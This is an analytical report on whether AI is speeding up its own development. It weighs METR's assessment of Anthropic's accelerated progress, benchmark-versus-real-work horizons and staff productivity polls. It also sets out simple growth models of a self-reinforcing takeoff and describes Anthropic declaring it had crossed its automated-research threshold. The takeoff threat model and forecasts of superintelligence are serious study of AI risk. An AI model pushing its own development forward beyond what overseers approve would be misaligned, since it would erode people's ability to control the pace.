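Finishing more projects does not necessarily raise output across the whole economy. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026).

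We would expect a gap of this size if AI sped up only one part of the work. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed for a release, and that AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, which matches a 180% rise. The other 64% takes as long as before, so the total time falls to 77% of what it was and a team can release 30% more software. Even if writing code took no time, the team could release only 56% more. OpenAI expects the same thing to happen in research, where the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit progress.

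As a result, a real acceleration in coding ability could have little effect on releases for some time. Slow growth in releases is therefore weak evidence against acceleration, but good evidence that coding benchmarks overstate how fast AI's practical effects are growing.

### Do benchmark extrapolations overstate real work?

The writer Ramez Naam argued in November 2026 that ECI scores imply much longer task horizons than agents achieve in real work. Naam uses a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon at 80% success. By this rule, the latest models would have horizons of roughly six to nine hours. In data from inside two companies, however, agents reach 80% success only on much shorter tasks.

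| Company | Length of real task with 80% success | How far the extrapolation exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| Google | About 9 minutes | 41-fold |
| OpenAI (adjusted by Naam) | About 16 minutes | 33-fold |

The forecasts in AI 2027, a 2025 scenario of very rapid AI progress, are more than 100 times higher than the real figures. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's real-work horizon at 80% success rose much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

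METR's tasks differ from real work in ways that make a performance gap likely. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of these differences. A computer can score every task, none requires working with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and very few penalize mistakes.

Part of the gap may exist because METR times people who are new to a task. Naam accepts that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If the companies' estimates assume such an expert, the unexplained gap could be as small as three- or fourfold. At the benchmark's pace of one doubling every four months, a gap of that size is a delay of about seven or eight months.

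Using an 80% success threshold also makes the real-world figures very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Suppose 15% of real requests fail because the instructions are unclear or a tool is broken. An agent must then succeed at 94% of the remaining requests to reach 80% overall. On a logistic curve with β = 0.5, this makes the 80% horizon about seven times shorter but the 50% horizon only 1.6 times shorter. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for such failures, but the right adjustment is uncertain.

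Even a very large gap between the benchmark and real-work horizons at one date does not show how fast either is growing. A real-work horizon 33 times shorter than the benchmark horizon would eventually catch up if it doubled every three months and the benchmark horizon doubled every four. Naam's finding that the gap is widening is therefore more important than the size of the gap.

OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. The table below uses METR's logistic formula and assumes that the two groups of tasks take people 2.8 and 5.7 hours, the midpoint of each range on a log scale.

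| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6-fold | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3-fold | 19 months |

At 50% success, the real-work horizon is growing almost as fast as the horizon on METR's benchmark, but at 80% it is growing slowly, as Naam says. Agents have become much better at long tasks without becoming much more reliable on short ones. A researcher who can check the results and discard the failures benefits from growth at 50%, while a company that wants to leave agents unsupervised needs growth at 80%.

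The 80% horizon estimates are much less reliable because they extrapolate from success rates that are all below 50%. If agents had completed 33% rather than 35% of the longer tasks in October, the estimated 80% horizon would be 24 minutes instead of 16, while the 50% horizon would barely change. Data on short tasks would make the 80% estimates more reliable.

A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. Agents would close it in about two years if real work followed the 50% trend, but would need about eight years if it followed the 80% trend.

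Naam makes a strong case that a benchmark horizon is not the length of task that AI can reliably complete at work. The case is much weaker as evidence about acceleration, because OpenAI's records begin in January 2026, after the suspected change of pace. Anthropic, the developer with the strongest evidence of a speed-up, has not published comparable figures on how often its agents succeed at real tasks of different lengths.

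## Does a steeper index mean that a takeoff has begun?

A takeoff is a period in which AI speeds up its own development so much that progress keeps getting faster. A takeoff has begun only if three things are true: AI is improving faster than before, AI's own work on research is the cause, and each gain will bring the next one sooner. An index gives direct evidence only of the first. A slope ratio of 2 could result from AI, new staff or better training data, and the extra progress could be about to grow or fade.

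### The case that AI is the cause

Nobody can rerun the past year at Anthropic without AI, so METR relied on indirect evidence. According to thezvi's extracts from its assessment, METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and found that interviews and surveys of staff were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of progress. METR guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration as of October 2026.

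If Anthropic is improving its models twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be 1.2 times what it was. AI would then be multiplying the pace by about 1.7 (2 divided by 1.2).

METR calls the 80% figure very uncertain, and outsiders can do little to check it. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for believing that AI is the main cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

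The timing makes it harder to attribute the speed-up to AI. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025. According to Zinner, Anthropic was fairly confident in its August 2026 risk report that the 2025 speed-up came from something other than AI, but it called AI a key factor in the faster pace continuing. Both claims could be true if, for instance, a better training method started the acceleration and AI sustained it after the easy gains from that method ran out.

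Even if training compute is ruled out, other inputs could explain the steeper index, so Imas and Garicano's finding remains a serious alternative explanation. Google DeepMind's steady index is another reason for caution, because it shows that heavy use of AI does not necessarily speed up progress.

### Why twelvefold productivity need not mean twelvefold progress

Anthropic's staff give much higher figures than the index does. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, users of the company's best internal model said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

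METR considers these answers very weak evidence. According to Infobae, METR's reasons include that staff put little effort into their answers and that a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company. METR had raised similar objections to a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, including the survey's small sample and the way it framed the questions.

People also misjudge how much AI helps them. In a METR trial from early 2025, AI tools made experienced open-source developers 20% slower, yet Todd notes that the developers greatly overestimated how much the tools had helped. That trial tested much older tools. METR began a new one in August 2025, but *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) judged its data unreliable. Many developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably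 made the measured benefit too small. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so the researchers could not tell how long each task had taken.

Counting the code that engineers produce avoids the problem of self-reports. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but acknowledges that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the code was as good as before, producing eight times as much still implies that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' effective output, but others at METR disagree.

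A commenter on Kwa's note described how work other than coding could limit research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on coding and half on work that AI cannot do, and every project needs both in fixed proportions. Even if coding took no time, they could finish only twice as many projects and would need only twice as much code. The rest of an eightfold increase in code would have to come from wordier code or from trying more ideas without finding more good ones.

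Anthropic's staff reported that Claude Mythos Preview had made them four times as productive, but Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated the true figure at about 1.6 times. In April 2026, Todd used Greenblatt's estimate to calculate that AI progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines productivity as "serial labor acceleration". A value of 4 means that Anthropic would do equally well without AI if its technical staff could work four hours for every hour that passed. Meetings, reading and thinking would all have to speed up as much as coding.

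Even a gain of that kind runs into two bottlenecks, which Cotra describes:

1. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If labour and experimental compute matter equally, and only labour increases, the rate at which researchers improve their methods rises with the square root of labour.
2. Better methods are only one source of progress. The other is growth in training compute, which does not speed up just because researchers work faster.

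Let L be the speed-up in labour and s the share of earlier progress that came from better methods. The new pace, as a multiple of the old one, is then

pace = (1 − s) + s · √L

| Speed-up in labour | Speed-up in methods | Overall pace if s = ½ | Overall pace if s = ⅔ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1.26 | 1.13 | 1.18 |
| 2 | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 12 | 3.46 | 2.23 | 2.64 |

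Greenblatt's estimate of 1.6 gives nearly the same result as Todd's calculation. A twelvefold gain gives an overall pace of 2.2 to 2.6, not far above METR's estimate for Anthropic. So the staff's figure and the index contradict each other less than they appear to, and most of the difference between 12 and 1.2 comes from the starting estimates of productivity.

Cotra estimates that AI initially had to speed up labour four- to ninefold to double the pace of progress, and that it may now have to do so about tenfold because the easiest discoveries have already been made. Cotra notes that this is close to the twelvefold gain in the polls.

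That match is weaker support than it seems because the polls describe October 2026, while the index covers a whole year. In February, the median Anthropic researcher reported a twofold gain with Claude Opus 4.6, which the formula converts to only a 1.2- to 1.3-fold increase in pace. AI alone is therefore unlikely to have doubled the pace at the start of the period, which fits METR's view that other causes mattered then.

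Nobody has measured the exponent of 0.5 (the square root) either. If labour mattered more than experimental compute and the exponent were 0.7, a twelvefold gain would multiply the pace by 3.3 to 4.1, but with an exponent of 0.3 the multiple would be only 1.6 to 1.7.

### When does progress feed on itself?

AI could speed up research considerably without starting a takeoff. Better AI produces more research, but each further improvement usually takes more research to find. Whether the speed-up compounds depends on which effect is stronger.

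A simple growth model captures this. Let A be the ability of AI. Suppose that AI produces research in proportion to A^a, and that the research needed for each further percentage gain in ability is proportional to A^b. Ability then grows at the rate

growth rate of A = k · A^(a − b)

where k is a constant. If a is greater than b, every gain raises the growth rate and progress keeps accelerating. If they are equal, growth is steadily exponential, and if a is smaller, growth slows down.

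For example, suppose that the first doubling of ability takes six months, and that each doubling makes the next one require 30% more research. If each doubling also raises research output by 50%, the next takes 1.3 / 1.5 = 87% as long. Successive doublings then take 6, 5.2 and 4.5 months, which is the hyperbolic pattern. If each doubling raises output by only 20%, successive doublings take 6, 6.5 and 7 months. Only the first case is a takeoff, although AI contributes more and more research in both.

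Real developers also hire people and buy chips, which can keep progress steady when the loop alone would slow down. But as Cotra explains, a faster pace uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Suppose that at the old pace, the research needed for each gain doubled every year, and hiring and chip purchases doubled research output every year to match. At twice the pace, the research needed quadruples every year. If hiring and purchases grow no faster than before, AI's contribution must double every year to keep progress from slowing. A fixed benefit from AI would raise the pace only temporarily.

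Evidence about the size of a and b is scarce. METR saw no significant bottleneck in algorithms, data or compute that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, and concluded that there was a significant risk of even faster acceleration. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it was not confident in its final view.

Anthropic's staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, so human judgement could still limit how much AI speeds up its own development. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes a 30 November essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wrote that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may soon be able to. METR has warned that research could accelerate substantially even before it is fully automated.

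Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research that makes later models more capable, and asked Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A wait of that length could noticeably slow a feedback loop, since Anthropic finished training three internal models between July and October. Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check whether Anthropic follows its own rule.

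### The first year of a feedback loop

An index cannot quickly show whether faster progress comes from a feedback loop or a one-time increase in pace. The table compares two hypothetical cases that both start from the ECI's recent trend of 14 points a year. In the first, the pace doubles to 28 points a year and stays there. In the second, it rises to 20 points a year and then doubles every year.

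| Months after the change | Points gained on the old trend | One-time doubling of pace | Feedback loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 7 | 14 | 12 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 21 | 20 |
| 12 | 14 | 28 | 29 |
| 18 | 21 | 42 | 53 |
| 24 | 28 | 56 | 87 |

During the first year, the two cases never differ by much more than 2 points, less than the recent 3-point revision to GPT-6 Astra's score. After 18 months the gap is 11 points, which analysts would probably notice, but by then AI in the feedback case would be improving four times as fast as on the old trend.

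Anthropic's suspected change of pace began in about October 2025, so METR's data cover roughly its first year. The data suggest a steeper slope but are far from sufficient to establish that the slope itself is increasing.

### How forecasters read the same trends

Forecasters who expect a takeoff soon rely on assumptions that go beyond the data. The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, built a model of how automated research could feed back into AI progress. Todd reported in April 2026 that the group's estimate of the productivity gain was close to Greenblatt's 1.6, and that its model put takeoff about two years after that point. The projected date depends on the model's assumptions, which in this case were the median assumptions of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's forecasters.

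METR's assessment led many forecasters to expect a faster takeoff. According to thezvi, a doubled pace is several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year. Todd extrapolated a different series, Anthropic's data on how much research Claude leads, and concluded that research there could plausibly be almost fully automated by the end of 2027.

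These forecasts are only as reliable as the assumption that the loop will keep strengthening. As the first-year comparison shows, a forecaster who instead assumed a one-time doubling could fit the same index scores about equally well and would predict a much later date.

Many forecasters expect time horizons to grow faster than exponentially, because a model that can plan and correct its mistakes over several weeks should be able to do so over several months. A reader of Todd's article objected that people do not develop this way, since a junior programmer who can finish a feature in a few weeks may still be unable to lead a project with a million lines of code. The objection is a good reason not to assume faster-than-exponential growth, though AI may not acquire skills in the same order as people.

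Naam's comparison with real work raises a different doubt. If success on benchmarks translates poorly into research, each point gained on the index strengthens the feedback loop less than the forecasts assume.

### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic has to decide what to do before anyone can settle these disputes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for managing severe risks, includes a threshold for automated research. Zinner explains that a model could meet it by replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company can also meet it through its overall pace, if three conditions hold:

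- Anthropic observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would otherwise make in two. It compares the pace both with what it would expect without significant help from AI and with the fastest sustained progress it has seen without such help.
- Automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- The trend, if it continues, seems likely to bring even greater acceleration.

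The threshold therefore covers pace, cause and feedback, but it requires less than proof of the last two. Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 of the policy that the threshold concerns the pace of progress, because readers could have taken the earlier wording to mean a doubling of researchers' productivity. By the formula above, doubled productivity would speed up progress by only 20% to 30%.

Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) called it plausible that the models of 15 July had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private version of the risk report, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. METR also said that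 the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

By 6 November, Cotra thought that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold. Four days later, Anthropic declared that it had. The declaration rested partly on expectations for future models, and Zinner notes that the company has not said which models it means or how much acceleration it expects from them.

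A good reason to let expectations count is that an index rises only after the research behind a new model is finished, so a rule that required a rise in the index would always trigger late. Anthropic told investors in early November that it had in the past identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

### What a factor of two demands of an index

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the errors in the data. At Anthropic's earlier pace of 13.6 AECI points a year, it amounts to 0.4 points a year.

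METR estimates the slope ratio at 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8, so it is unclear whether the true ratio exceeds 2. If we treat the interval as a bell curve on a log scale and ignore all other evidence, the chance that it does is between 35% and 55%. With errors of this size, the estimate would have to be above about 2.5 or below about 1.4 for the whole interval to fall on one side of 2.

Given this uncertainty, a company could act as soon as the data no longer rule out a doubling, but it would have to accept more false alarms, which were already common in Ho and colleagues' simulations. If it waits until the data rule out anything less than a doubling, a feedback loop could have been running for more than a year by then. Anthropic's policy lets the company act on what it expects, which is closer to acting early but leaves more to the company's judgement.

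Companies also define their thresholds differently and often rely on private tests. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum threshold for automated research, based on the observed rate of AI progress. The procedure is to measure progress, establish a baseline trend, and then check whether a new model breaks it. A shared rule would make it harder for a developer to choose a convenient test, and outsiders could audit the result.

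The ECI is an obvious candidate for the common yardstick because it is public and covers every major developer. But whether it showed a takeoff would depend heavily on the baseline and the date. In mid-November 2026, the adjusted 12-month gain of about 21 points was 1.5 times the trend for reasoning models and 2.5 times the trend before April 2024. At the end of August, the 12-month gain was 0.9 times the trend for reasoning models.

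An auditor with access to unreleased models could add them to the ECI's public data if developers ran the same benchmarks on them and reported when their training ended.
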